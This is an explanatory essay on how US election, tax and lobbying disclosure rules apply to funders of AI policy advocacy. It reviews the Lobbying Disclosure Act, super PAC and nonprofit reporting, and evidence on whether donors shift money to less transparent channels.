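# Designing funding disclosure rules for AI policy advocacy on all sides

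## Channels of advocacy money and what each must disclose

Funding disclosure rules require people who pay for political advocacy to reveal that they have done so. In the United States, these rules are spread across election, tax and lobbying law, which Congress wrote at different times for different reasons. All three now affect the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies, their investors, charitable foundations and individual donors fund much of that debate through lobbyists, election advertising, campaign groups, research and journalism. What the public can find out about a payment depends mostly on the recipient organization's legal form, and much less on the amount. Naming funders under a new rule could therefore make advocates more accountable, or it could move their money into channels that reveal less.

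Disclosure here means filing with an authority, or publishing, a report that names who paid for advocacy. A disclaimer is a notice on the message itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019) makes the same distinction for election advertising. A sample disclaimer from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) begins "Paid for by the Court Jesters Union PAC", then gives a web address and states that no candidate authorized the ad. The disclaimer tells viewers the committee's name, but to learn who funds the committee they have to look up its disclosure reports, if it files any.

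### The seven channels

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | How often | Does the public see donors' names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | Lobbying firms, and organizations with their own lobbyists, to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House | Quarterly, plus a report on political contributions twice a year | It sees the client, but rarely the client's funders |
| Super PAC | The committee, to the FEC | Monthly, or quarterly in election years and twice a year otherwise | Yes, above $200 a year, though the name may be an intermediary's |
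| 501(c)(4) group | The group, to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS); also to the FEC if it buys certain election ads | Yearly to the IRS; to the FEC when it spends | Generally no |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | The charity, to the IRS | Yearly | No, though the IRS sees large donors |
| Private foundation | The foundation, to the IRS | Yearly | Yes, along with every grant it pays |
| Ballot measure committee | The committee, to a state or local election authority | Varies by state | Usually, above a threshold that the state sets |
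| Grant to a think tank or newsroom | No separate duty; the ordinary filings of funder and recipient apply | Yearly, where they file | Depends on the funder: a private foundation lists the grant, an individual or company need not |

Lobbying is paid contact with officials, or work supporting it, meant to influence law or policy. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest yearly review by Congress's audit office, sets out who must register. A lobbying firm must register a client when it receives or expects more than $3,500 from that client in a quarter, and an organization with in-house lobbyists must register when it expects to spend more than $16,000 in a quarter. Their quarterly reports list the client, the lobbyists, the issue areas, the chambers and agencies lobbied, and the amount of money involved. An organization affiliated with the client is listed only if it contributes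 more than $5,000 in a quarter and also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying, so the reports omit a large donor who stays out of the group's lobbying strategy.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, provided it acts independently of candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when court rulings removed restrictions on corporate and union election spending and limits on contributions to committees that only spend independently. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) confirms that super PACs must follow the ordinary reporting rules for political committees, so they must disclose the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who contributes more than $200 in a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that these reports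 do not necessarily reveal the original source of the money, meaning the person or business that first earned it. If a group or company received the money and passed it on to the super PAC, the report names that intermediary.

The rules are most intricate for 501(c)(4) groups, tax-exempt social welfare organizations that may lobby freely and do some election work. What such a group must tell the FEC turns on the wording and placement of its ads:

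- An *independent expenditure* pays for a message that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat. A group that spends more than $250 on these reports quarterly, and under guidance that the FEC (2018) issued after losing a court case, it must name those who gave it more than $200 for political purposes. Faster reports, due within 24 or 48 hours of larger spending, need not name donors.
- An *electioneering communication* is a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a candidate shortly before an election without any such call. Above $10,000, the group reports the spending, but it names donors of $1,000 or more only if they gave for the purpose of furthering such ads.

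The court case shows that one phrase can determine which donors a group must disclose. The old FEC regulation covered only donors who gave to further "the reported" expenditure, and hardly anyone earmarks a gift that precisely. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) describes the result in the 2012 Ohio Senate race, where Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4), reported more than $6 million in independent expenditures and no donors.

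The FEC's donor rules don't cover ads outside both categories, such as an online ad that names a candidate without urging a vote. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, lists growing use of unregulated online spending among the ways funders stay hidden. The only regular filing for such ads is the yearly tax return, which is why the nonprofit arm of the AI industry super PAC Leading the Future did not have to name its donors, while the super PAC did (NOTUS, 2026).

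Ballot measure committees campaign for or against proposals that voters decide directly. The FEC oversees only races for Congress and the presidency, so state law governs these committees, and disclosure thresholds and deadlines vary by state. No disclosure rules apply specifically to think tanks and newsrooms. Many are public charities and file charity returns, which commercial newsrooms do not.

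### Why foundations open their books and charities do not

Public charities and private foundations are both 501(c)(3) organizations. Neither may campaign for candidates, and public charities may do only limited lobbying. A public charity either draws support from a broad public or is an institution such as a school, hospital or church. Any other 501(c)(3) is a private foundation, typically endowed by a single family or company.

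Most sizable tax-exempt groups file a yearly return, Form 990, with a list of contributors attached as Schedule B. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity generally gives the IRS the name and address of anyone who contributed $5,000 or more. A charity with broad public support lists only those whose gifts also exceed 2% of its total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity that took in $700,000 leaves out a donor of $11,000, because 2% comes to $14,000. By the same rule, a charity that takes in $50 million does not have to list a donor of $1 million, even in the confidential copy it files with the IRS.

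The public copy omits contributors' names. *Internal Revenue Code § 6104* gives the IRS no authority to release them, except for contributors to private foundations and political organizations. The IRS also no longer routinely collects the names of contributors to 501(c)(4) groups, a change that the Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Description of H.R. 8293* (2024) attributes to regulations of May 2020. These groups still report the amounts of large contributions, but they write "N/A" in place of the names, which they keep in their own records and provide if the IRS asks.

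Foundations file Form 990-PF instead. Anyone may ask to see the return, including its list of contributors (Schedule B) and its list of grants. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require a foundation to list every grant it paid during the year and to describe its purpose in more detail than a label like "educational". An outsider can therefore trace money both into and out of a foundation.

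The difference goes back to mid-century suspicion of foundations. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, Congress placed new restrictions on charities in 1950 but exempted the kinds now called public charities. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 kept the split. Learning to Give's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* says the act guaranteed public access to foundations' reports on their grants but left the donor lists of service-providing charities private. FindLaw's *Exempt Organizations* explains that the parallel lobbying rules were looser for public charities because lawmakers expected the public to watch them more closely. This makes some sense, because a charity that must keep raising money answers to its donors, while an endowed foundation answers to hardly anyone. The argument is weaker for an advocacy charity that gets most of its money from a few very large gifts, which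 the tax rules allow as long as enough of its support (a third, under the usual test) comes from a wider public.

A foundation's public return shows each grant and its stated purpose, but a reader can't tell from it whether the money freed up other funds for lobbying. Foundations pay an excise tax on lobbying, as the IRS explains, but they may fund charities that lobby. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a general grant is not taxed if the foundation has not earmarked it for influencing legislation, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying. For a single project, the IRS's *Specific project grants* also limits the foundation's grants for the year to the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a project costs $1.2 million and $200,000 of that is for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $1 million.

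### Three aims that can come apart

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal disclosure rules because they inform voters and help prevent corruption. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court also relied on a third reason, that disclosure helps regulators enforce other laws, such as contribution limits. These aims still matter legally because a compelled disclosure rule must be substantially related to an important public interest. The findings in a U.S. House of Representatives bill (2026) repeat all three aims and state that disclosure can serve them only if it is timely and complete and identifies the original source of the money.

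Existing rules rarely manage all of that at once. A public charity's Schedule B gives the tax authority donors' names to check, but the charity's audience doesn't see them. A disclaimer reaches people while they are watching the ad, but it gives them only the name of a committee they may never have heard of. Form 990-PF is thorough but slow. It is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the foundation's tax year ends, so a calendar-year foundation that pays a grant in January 2026 need not disclose it until May 2027, or later with the automatic extension. That is soon enough for an auditor or a historian, but too late for a legislator weighing a think tank's testimony in the spring of 2026.

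Deterring improper influence is harder than either of the other aims, because it requires outsiders to connect a gift with an official's decision. Donors who are anonymous to the public can still tell the politician they helped about their gift, in which case secrecy only keeps the public from scrutinizing the relationship.

Disclosure rules can also require too much. A voter learns almost nothing from the address and employer of someone who gave $250, although such records help a regulator add up gifts and catch donors who exceed a limit. The Brennan Center (2026), which favors campaign finance disclosure, complains that the federal system provides too much information about some donors and leaves others completely hidden. Lowering the reporting threshold would add to the excess information about small donors and do nothing to reveal the hidden ones.

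### One gift by four routes

Suppose an investor in AI companies has $1 million to spend against a federal AI bill, and makes the gift in March 2026.

If the investor gives the money directly to a super PAC that files quarterly, the super PAC's mid-April report lists the investor's name, address, occupation and employer, along with the date and amount of the contribution. The ads name only the super PAC.

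If the investor instead gives to a 501(c)(4) group that runs ads about the bill without mentioning a candidate, the FEC receives no report. The group's tax return, due in 2027, lists a $1 million contribution from "N/A". If the group also lobbies, its lobbying reports list its own name and expenses.

The same group could pass the money on to the super PAC. Federal law bans giving in another person's name, so the investor attaches no instructions and the group decides what to do with the money. The super PAC then reports the group as its $1 million donor. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money 'security blanket'* describes corporations using this route with an understanding that the group will forward the funds. This is perhaps the most misleading of the four routes, because the public record looks complete.

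Last, the investor could put the money into a family foundation, which makes a grant to a think tank for research on AI regulation. The public can then see the investor's gift to the foundation, the grant, its recipient and its purpose, but not until May 2027. No law requires the think tank to mention the grant in the research. If the investor had paid the think tank directly, no public filing would have had to name the investor.

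### Substitution

The four channels are imperfect substitutes, but they are close enough that a donor who wants privacy can move money or activity from a channel that must disclose to one that need not. This substitution is the main practical objection to disclosure rules that cover one channel at a time, though people on every side of the debate assert it more often than they demonstrate it.

Convincing evidence that a disclosure rule moved money between channels would have three parts. Spending in the regulated channel should fall after the rule takes effect. Spending in a less regulated channel should rise by a similar amount at about the same time, ideally from the same donors. A comparison group, such as similar organizations or states that the rule did not affect, should show that the change would not have happened anyway. A fall in regulated spending is not enough by itself, because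 donors may have stopped giving altogether. That would be a chilling effect, in which people give or speak less because they fear being identified, and it calls for a different remedy.

After the 2018 ruling on independent expenditures, some 501(c) groups said they would cut back or stop such spending. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways they could stay active without naming donors: give to a super PAC, take money from limited liability companies (which have no "donors" in the usual sense), or switch to electioneering communications. Independent expenditures by groups other than political committees did then shrink. They totaled $197.2 million in the 2016 election cycle, about 12% of all independent expenditures. By 2024, they were down to $86.0 million, less than 2% of the $4.43 billion total (FEC 2025).

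Some of the money may have gone to super PACs through dark money groups. (Dark money is political spending whose original donors stay unnamed.) Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that, over the 18 months to June 2026, allied dark money groups gave $197.7 million to the four main super PACs working on congressional races. This is the first of the three escape routes, used on a large scale. Substitution is a plausible explanation for these figures, but they don't prove it or show how much of the decline it explains. Total independent spending nearly tripled between 2016 and 2024, so almost any alternative channel would show a rise, and groups could already give to super PACs before the ruling. There is also no set of similar groups unaffected by the ruling to use as a comparison.

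## The US Lobbying Disclosure Act and advocates who do not register

An advocate can stay off the public record by remaining outside the legal definition of a lobbyist, without changing employers or clients or moving money to a different kind of organization. How easy this is depends on the details of the federal statute, which Congress has overhauled twice because the existing rules left too much lobbying undisclosed.

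Garland (2009) recounts the history of the Act in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. A 1946 law required paid lobbyists to register and to name everyone who gave $500 or more toward their lobbying. Congress concluded that the law produced little meaningful information and replaced it with the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The new Act defined lobbying more broadly and covered the executive branch as well as Congress, but it did not generally require lobbyists to name contributors. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 amended the 1995 Act to require reports quarterly instead of twice a year, raise the maximum civil fine from $50,000 to $200,000, and allow prison terms of up to five years for anyone who "knowingly and corruptly" broke the rules.

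### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), a person is a lobbyist for a particular client only if all of the following are true:

- The client pays for the person's services.
- Those services include more than one lobbying contact.
- Lobbying activities take up at least 20 percent of the time the person spends on that client's work over a three-month period.

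A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, regulations, contracts or nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President, and senior political appointees, but generally not career civil servants. The statute has 19 exceptions. Under them, a think tank can publish a report urging Congress to pass an AI bill, testify for the bill at a hearing, and answer a committee's written request for information, all without making a lobbying contact.

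"Lobbying activities" is a broader term than "lobbying contacts". It includes planning, research meant for use in contacts, and coordination with other lobbyists, so people can't apply the 20 percent test by counting only the time they spend with officials.

However, the test compares lobbying with the person's other work for the same client. A consultant who spends 30 hours in three months lobbying Congress for an AI company, and does nothing else for it, is a lobbyist. If the consultant also bills the company for 130 hours of general business advice in that period, the same 30 hours of lobbying make up just under 19 percent of the work, and the consultant is not a lobbyist under the test.

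A firm can also avoid registering by dividing the work. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate issue jointly, gives the example of two lawyers serving one client. The first spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, including some contacts with officials. The second spends 25 percent of his time on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

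The money thresholds for registering matter only once somebody qualifies as a lobbyist. They are now $3,500 a quarter for a lobbying firm and $16,000 a quarter for an organization with its own lobbyists. The law adjusts them for inflation every four years, next in 2029. An organization has to count all its lobbying expenses toward the $16,000, including fees to outside firms and the time of employees who are not lobbyists.

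### What the quarterly reports leave out

A lobbyist's employer must register within 45 days and then report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. These reports are due much sooner than a nonprofit's tax return. As of early December 2026, the public can already read reports on lobbying from July to September.

The reports are also fairly specific about subject matter. The U.S. House of Representatives tells lobbyists that a bill number alone is not enough, because the client may care about only one provision in a long bill. Each newly listed lobbyist must disclose any senior government or congressional job from the previous 20 years.

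Even a complete report has large gaps, though:

- **Position.** The client need not reveal whether it supports or opposes a bill, or what amendment it wants.
- **Officials.** The report lists "Senate" or the name of an agency, but not the people the lobbyists spoke to or the dates.
- **Spending on each issue.** There is one total per client. A reader cannot divide it between, say, AI safety and corporate tax.
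- **Grassroots campaigns.** Under the Act's own definitions, the cost of placing ads that ask the public to contact their representatives does not count as lobbying.

The grassroots exclusion can produce odd results. In one official example, a company wants the government to build a bypass. It hires one firm to help write a lobbying strategy and another to place ads encouraging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of writing the strategy but not the fees for placing the ads, which could easily be many times larger.

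People who register mostly seem to fill in the forms correctly. In its latest audit, GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses on 94 percent of quarterly reports, though about 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job. But the audit samples filed reports, and the law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't.

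### The duty to name coalition members

When several companies lobby through a coalition or trade association, the lobbying report lists that group as the client. Congress anticipated in 1995 that companies could hide behind such groups, so it required registrants to also name any organization that paid more than $10,000 in six months toward the lobbying and planned, supervised or controlled it "in whole or in major part".

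The earlier test made the duty easy to avoid because, if a dozen companies shared control of the lobbying, none of them necessarily controlled a major part. The 2007 Act replaced it with the current test, which asks whether a paying organization "actively participates" in directing the lobbying, so participants no longer had to dominate the lobbying to be named. This mattered more than the change to the money threshold, which hardly moved, from $10,000 every six months to today's $5,000 a quarter.

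Under the official guidance, active participation includes choosing lobbyists, setting legislative priorities or sitting on a committee that oversees lobbying, but not paying dues, receiving updates or attending a general meeting. Suppose ten organizations each put $50,000 into a new coalition, and a vice president from one of them belongs to the informal group that directs the coalition's strategy. The coalition must disclose that organization, but it can leave out a member that pays the same amount and takes no part in directing strategy.

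Start-up money can also count as a contribution. The guidance describes a parent company that sets up a subsidiary with $1 million, which the subsidiary uses for its lobbyist's salary and office. The parent has probably met the $5,000 contribution threshold, and if it also helps direct the lobbying, the subsidiary must name the parent.

A coalition does not have to name a participant in its filing if it lists that organization as a member or contributor on its public website and gives the page's address in the filing. This exception does not cover participants that control the lobbying in whole or in major part, which under the guidance generally means at least 20 percent control. The coalition does not have to disclose on the website how much each member paid or which members shaped the lobbying.

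The other exception covers individuals. The rule applies only to organizations, and under the U.S. Code it does not require any information about individual members or donors. A billionaire could pay for most of a group's lobbying and help choose its strategy without appearing in the group's lobbying reports, while a company that did the same would have to be listed.

Congress took a stricter approach to foreign entities. A registrant must name a foreign entity that directly or indirectly finances a major part of the client's activities, whether or not it has any say in the lobbying, and must give the amount of any contribution over $5,000. The Act therefore already has a test based on money alone, but Congress has not applied it to domestic funders.

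Few lobbyists report coalition participants. GAO sampled 101 reports, and only four of the lobbyists behind them told GAO that they worked with such organizations. One of the four had not disclosed it. The true number could be higher, because GAO had no outside source to verify the answers.

### The manufacturers' lawsuit

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) sued to stop the new rule in February 2008. NAM had more than 11,000 corporate members and kept its membership list confidential. It said that hundreds of members paid enough to meet the money threshold, and that the old wording had never been a problem because no single member would qualify "[a]s long as several members were involved". A federal trial judge upheld the rule. SCOTUSblog's *NAM rebuffed on lobbying law* (2008) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts then refused to block it during the appeal. The appeals court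 also upheld the rule in September 2009.

Supporters of the rule in Congress had said that it would expose "stealth coalitions", which lobby under innocuous names without identifying their backers. NAM replied that such a coalition could avoid disclosure by relying on the lobbyists of one or two members instead of hiring its own. Those members would file ordinary reports, and the others would stay hidden. Garland was unpersuaded, since NAM had offered no evidence that this was feasible or common, and a company might not want to be the only public face of a controversial campaign. If lobbyists did find a new loophole, Congress could close it later. This answers the constitutional question well, because a law can be valid even if some coalitions evade it, but it doesn't show how many took the route that NAM described.

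NAM also warned of a chilling effect. Its general counsel argued that companies known to be lobbying on subjects such as global warming or asbestos could face boycotts, lawsuits or even violence, and cited five newspaper articles and one lawsuit, none of which mentioned NAM. NAM already identified more than 250 members on its website but gave no example of anyone retaliating against them for it. The court contrasted this with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the NAACP had shown that its members lost jobs and faced physical threats after their names became known. A group with similar evidence could still win an exemption.

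The court found that the rule survived strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and no less restrictive rule that would work about as well. This test is at least as demanding as exacting scrutiny, the usual test for compelled disclosure, which requires a substantial relation to an important public interest and narrow tailoring. However, the court did not require Congress to prove that disclosure improves government, calling the case for transparency "a value judgment" that legislators were entitled to make. The decision is therefore strong authority that Congress may require coalitions to name their active members, but it is not evidence that naming them has any effect.

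NAM suggested limiting the rule to groups that had registered within the last two or three years, because stealth coalitions tend to be short-lived. The court answered that this would burden new voices more than established ones and might itself be unlawful. In a young field like AI policy, NAM's version would have covered recently founded safety groups but not the older trade associations that represent technology companies.

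### Evidence of unregistered lobbying

The best-known example of an unregistered advocate is Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats who became a "policy advisor" at the law firm Alston and Bird. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, tested whether this case was part of a pattern. The economists identified former members of Congress and congressional staff who went to work for lobbying firms between 1998 and 2012 but did not register. They then checked whether a firm's reported lobbying revenue changed when one of these people arrived or left. They found 104 of them across about 4,600 firms. The main results come from the 129 largest firms, which employed 43 of the 104.

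Revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when an unregistered former official joined. Most of the increase came from new clients, not from higher fees for existing ones. The economists ran several checks on whether firms were hiring these people because they were already growing. The increase coincided with the person's arrival, and the firms were not systematically hiring registered lobbyists at the same time. The economists also used archived web pages to identify other unregistered employees, who had never worked in Congress, and found no strong effect on revenue when those people joined.

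The size of the effect casts doubt on the 20 percent test. An unregistered former official brought in about as much as a registered lobbyist of median skill. To stay within the legal limit, the former official would have had to do this in roughly a fifth of the time. d'Este and colleagues conclude that these people were either exceptionally good or, in many cases, over the limit.

The study can't rule out a third possibility, in which a famous former senator attracts clients by reputation, advises them on strategy, and leaves the meetings with officials to registered colleagues. The firm's revenue would rise, mostly through new clients, without anyone breaking the law. Revenue data show what clients paid but not who spoke to whom, so the finding isn't a count of violations. It is still a problem for the Act, because clients were evidently paying for something valuable that the public record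 didn't attribute to anyone.

The political scientists LaPira and Thomas made a broader estimate, using professional biographies to compare registered lobbyists with other paid policy advocates in Washington. According to d'Este and colleagues, they estimated that the two groups were about the same size. The second group included people at think tanks and political consultancies who write reports or run publicity campaigns. Many of them may never contact an official on a client's behalf, so the estimate does not mean that there is one illegal lobbyist for every legal one. It is closer to a measure of the workforce to which lobbying could move.

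The revenue study covers little of that workforce. Draca (2023) writes that its evidence may be "the tip of the iceberg", because the data exclude organizations without a lobbying practice, such as think tanks. The data also omit companies' in-house lobbying departments, which matter a great deal in AI policy.

### Did the 2007 law drive lobbyists off the register?

The fall in the number of registered federal lobbyists after 2007 is consistent with tighter disclosure rules having pushed people out. But someone who stops filing may also have retired, changed careers, or kept the same job and cut lobbying to 19 percent of their time, just below the Act's 20 percent threshold. To show substitution, we would need to find former registrants working as unregistered advocates.

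d'Este and colleagues do find growth at about the right time. Large firms employed almost no unregistered former officials before 2005, and the number climbed quickly from 2007. The economists worried that their main source, a company founded in 2006, had simply missed earlier cases, so they researched about 300 congressional staff who had left between 2004 and 2007. They found very few additional cases, which suggests that the increase was real. By 2012, at the 28 large firms that had ever employed them, unregistered former officials were 11 percent as numerous as registered ones.

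However, the number of registered former officials at those firms also grew. If the 2007 law had mainly caused people to switch from registered to unregistered, we might expect the registered group to have shrunk. The law may have slowed that group's growth, but there is no unaffected group of firms to compare with.

There are also other explanations for the timing. The 2007 Act also introduced or extended "cooling-off" periods, which restrict former members of Congress and senior staff from lobbying for one or two years after they leave. A former official who wanted to join a lobbying firm immediately therefore had a strong reason to take an advisory job, whatever the disclosure rules required. Palmer and Schneer (2019), cited by d'Este and colleagues, found that cooling-off rules diverted members of Congress from lobbying to corporate boards. This substitution was caused by a restriction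 on employment rather than a duty to disclose.

In 2009, President Obama issued an order that restricted recent lobbyists from taking jobs in the administration, which gave anyone hoping for an appointment another reason not to register. This fits the finding that unregistered former officials leaned Democratic, although Democrats were also more valuable to lobbying firms while their party held power. The growth began in 2007, so the order didn't start it, but it may have helped it continue.

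Weak enforcement made all of this easier. Nobody independently checks how lobbyists calculate their 20 percent. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which enforces the Act, reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions for 2025 to GAO. It had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and in about 46 percent of them the lobbyist had since filed the missing reports. But these referrals concern people who register and then fail to file reports. Someone who never registers is unlikely to come to the office's attention, so registering can increase a person's legal risk.

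Enforcement was already weak before 2007, so weak enforcement alone can't explain a rise that began that year. More likely, it let people safely avoid registering once registration became more burdensome. The studies cannot separate the burden of disclosure from that of the cooling-off periods and the Obama order, because all three affected many of the same people within about two years.

I think the most useful lesson is that people may avoid registering if the law attaches other consequences to it. Many lobbyists would have little reason to avoid registering if it only meant publishing a client's name. When it can also keep them from getting a government job later, some of the people the public would most like to see on the register stay off it.

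### Comparing AI companies with AI safety groups

AI companies and the groups that campaign for stronger AI safeguards file the same lobbying forms, but the spending totals they report aren't directly comparable.

One reason is that a large technology company lobbies on many subjects. If it reports $2 million for a quarter and lists AI, taxes and immigration among its issues, readers cannot tell how much of that was for AI. For a group that works only on AI, the whole total counts as AI lobbying.

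Filers can also choose between definitions of lobbying. Charities may use the tax definition, which includes state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, and companies may use a similar one. Suppose a safety charity and an AI company each spend $50,000 on lobbying Congress and another $50,000 on ads urging people to call their senators about a bill. If the charity uses the tax definition and the company uses the Act's own, the charity reports $100,000 and the company reports $50,000. The form shows which method the filer used, but rankings of totals usually omit this.

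Adding up everyone's reports creates a different error, because some spending is counted twice. An AI company must include in its own report its payments to outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. If it spends $300,000 on its own staff, $200,000 on a firm and $100,000 through dues, it reports $600,000. The firm and the association then report their $200,000 and $100,000 as well. Adding all three reports gives $900,000, although the company spent only $600,000 on lobbying.

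The larger problem is that the forms reveal only some kinds of funder. The table shows how the current rules apply to people and organizations that might pay for lobbying on an AI bill.

| Who pays | Do lobbying reports name them? |
|---|---|
| An AI company with its own registered lobbyists | Yes, as the client, with a quarterly total |
| An AI company that pays a trade association over $5,000 a quarter for lobbying and helps direct it | Yes, unless the association uses the website exception; no amount appears either way |
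| An AI company that pays the same dues but has no active role | No |
| A foundation that supports a safety group and stays out of its lobbying | No, though the foundation's tax return lists the grant |
| An individual who funds an industry group or a safety group | No, even if that person helps direct the lobbying |

When an AI company lobbies in its own name, the report usually shows who is paying, because the client is usually the funder. When a safety group funded by donations lobbies, the report names the group but not its donors. Companies that lobby through an association get the same privacy if they leave the strategy to a few other members.

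## State election spending after Citizens United

State elections sometimes provide the unaffected comparison group that studies of federal rules lack. In January 2010, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* ended bans on corporate election spending in 20 states, while the other states had no such bans.

The case began as a dispute about disclosure. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, had made a hostile documentary about Hillary Clinton, then running for president, and wanted to advertise it on television without naming its donors. When a media consortium offered to carry the film on demand for $1.2 million, the group also challenged the federal law that barred corporations from paying for such messages with their own funds. The Court asked both sides to argue the broader question, then struck down the ban 5 to 4 and upheld the disclosure rules 8 to 1. Corporations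 still could not give money to federal candidates, but they could now make unlimited independent expenditures.

### Comparing states with and without a ban

*Citizens United, States Divided* (Spencer and Wood, 2014) treats the ruling as a natural experiment, an outside event that changed the law in some states but not others. Of the 20 states with spending bans, 18 had repealed them or stopped enforcing them by July 2010. North Carolina's repeal did not receive federal approval until 2011, and Montana defended its ban in court until 2012.

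The two researchers used records from the National Institute on Money in State Politics, a nonprofit that had compiled independent spending for 18 states. They left out North Carolina, and also Florida, whose records covered only ballot measures, on which corporations could already spend. That left 11 states that had lost a ban and 5 that never had one, which together held about half of the U.S. population. The states were mostly those with accessible records, not a random sample, so the study can't show what happened where disclosure was worst.

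Spencer and Wood estimated the ruling's effect using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much spending changed between 2006 and 2010 in the states that lost a ban, then subtracted the change in the other states. This method assumes that spending in both groups would have followed the same trend without the ruling.

| | 2006 | 2010 | Increase | Increase per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
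| 11 states that lost a ban | $40 million | $72 million | $32 million (80%) | About 39 cents |
| 5 states that never had one | $38 million | $51 million | $13 million (34.2%) | About 20 cents |

Spending grew more than twice as fast in the states that lost a ban. If it had grown there by only 34.2 percent, it would have reached about $54 million in 2010 instead of $72 million. Spencer and Wood put the excess at $19 million and say it could reflect the ruling, peculiarities of the states, or chance.

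They also give the effect as 18.8 cents per resident, or roughly $15.5 million across the about 82.3 million residents of the states that lost a ban. The larger figure assumes that, without the ruling, spending would have grown by the same percentage in both groups of states, while the smaller one assumes it would have grown by the same number of cents per resident. The data cover only two elections, so there is no earlier trend to show which assumption is better.

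The comparison also depends heavily on one contest. Union spending on California's 2010 race for governor accounted for 62 percent of the comparison group's increase. Without that spending, the group's total would have grown by about 13 percent, and the ruling would appear to have had a larger effect.

Spencer and Wood then ran a regression to control for differences between states in political competition, income and population. Each state counted once per election, which left only 32 observations. The central estimate was that losing a ban multiplied spending by about 3.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of more than half to a fifty-fold rise, so the result was not statistically significant. The 80 and 34 percent figures accurately describe what happened in these 16 states, but they are weak evidence of how much of the change the ruling caused.

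### Who spent the new money

In the 11 states that lost a ban, the only money corporations spent in their own names in 2010 was $100 from an Alaskan lumber company. Union spending in those states rose by just 4 percent. Of the $32 million increase in spending, $25 million came from 501(c) nonprofits and 527 groups, which are political committees named after a section of the tax code.

Spencer and Wood conclude that nearly all the new money went through organizations with weak disclosure, and that companies and unions were using these organizations to avoid being identified. "Nearly all" is a little strong for 78 percent. The data also combine two types of organization with different legal duties. The 501(c) groups did not have to name their donors. The 527 groups did, although in many states finding those names required a formal records request. We therefore can't tell how much of the $25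 million was legally anonymous and how much came from donors whose names were just hard to look up. Legal anonymity would call for a new duty to disclose, while records that are hard to find might only need a better website.

The data also do not show that companies supplied the money. The increase came mainly from groups that spent between about $1,000 and $40,000, which does not look like a few corporations giving enormous sums. However, one company could have given $10,000 to each of 100 groups without being detected. Companies might also have used these groups for reasons besides secrecy, since the groups already knew how to make and place political ads.

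Even if companies did choose nonprofits for their anonymity, this would not show that disclosure rules drive money away. The ruling removed a ban but did not change the disclosure rules, and corporations in the affected states had no lawful direct spending to move. At most, the study suggests that companies newly allowed to spend prefer a private route when one is available. Predicting the effect of a new disclosure rule also requires knowing how many donors would accept being named, how many would find another route, and how many would stop giving.

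Spencer and Wood tested one version of the idea that restricting political spending always shifts the money elsewhere. If it does, banning independent spending should have increased direct contributions to candidates. They compared contributions to candidates for governor in 19 states before and after each adopted a ban, and found no relationship between the bans and contributions. This is only modest evidence against substitution, because many states also prohibited corporations and unions from giving directly to candidates.

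### How donors respond to stricter disclosure

In a later study, *In the Shadows of Sunlight*, Wood and Spencer (2016) tracked individual contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008 to see how donors responded to changes in disclosure. When a state made contributions more visible to the public, fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving on average. Small donors and people with unusual political views were no more likely to stop than anyone else, although courts have often assumed they would be.

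The Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?*, a trade association's summary of the research, gives more detail. The data covered 175,000 contributions in 14 states that strengthened disclosure and 5 that did not. Donors in the states that strengthened disclosure became about two to five percentage points less likely to give again, relative to donors in the other states. A candidate with 20 previous donors would therefore lose one at most. The association notes that state races are often won by two to five points, but this compares a share of donors with a share of votes.

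This study tests for a chilling effect much more directly than the study of spending bans, and it found very little. But it followed only people who had already given, so it missed anyone who never donated because of the publicity. It also did not track where the lost donors' money went. A retired teacher who stops giving $100 to a state senator probably just keeps the money, but a company or a wealthy investor can pay lawyers to find another channel. A small effect on ordinary donors therefore does not rule out substitution by large ones.

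Surveys suggest some people do try to avoid being named. In a 2011 survey experiment, La Raja found that some respondents declined to give or chose an amount below their state's disclosure threshold. La Raja's *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2013) reports that people surrounded by others with opposing political views were more likely to give less or nothing, probably because they feared friction with neighbors and co-workers.

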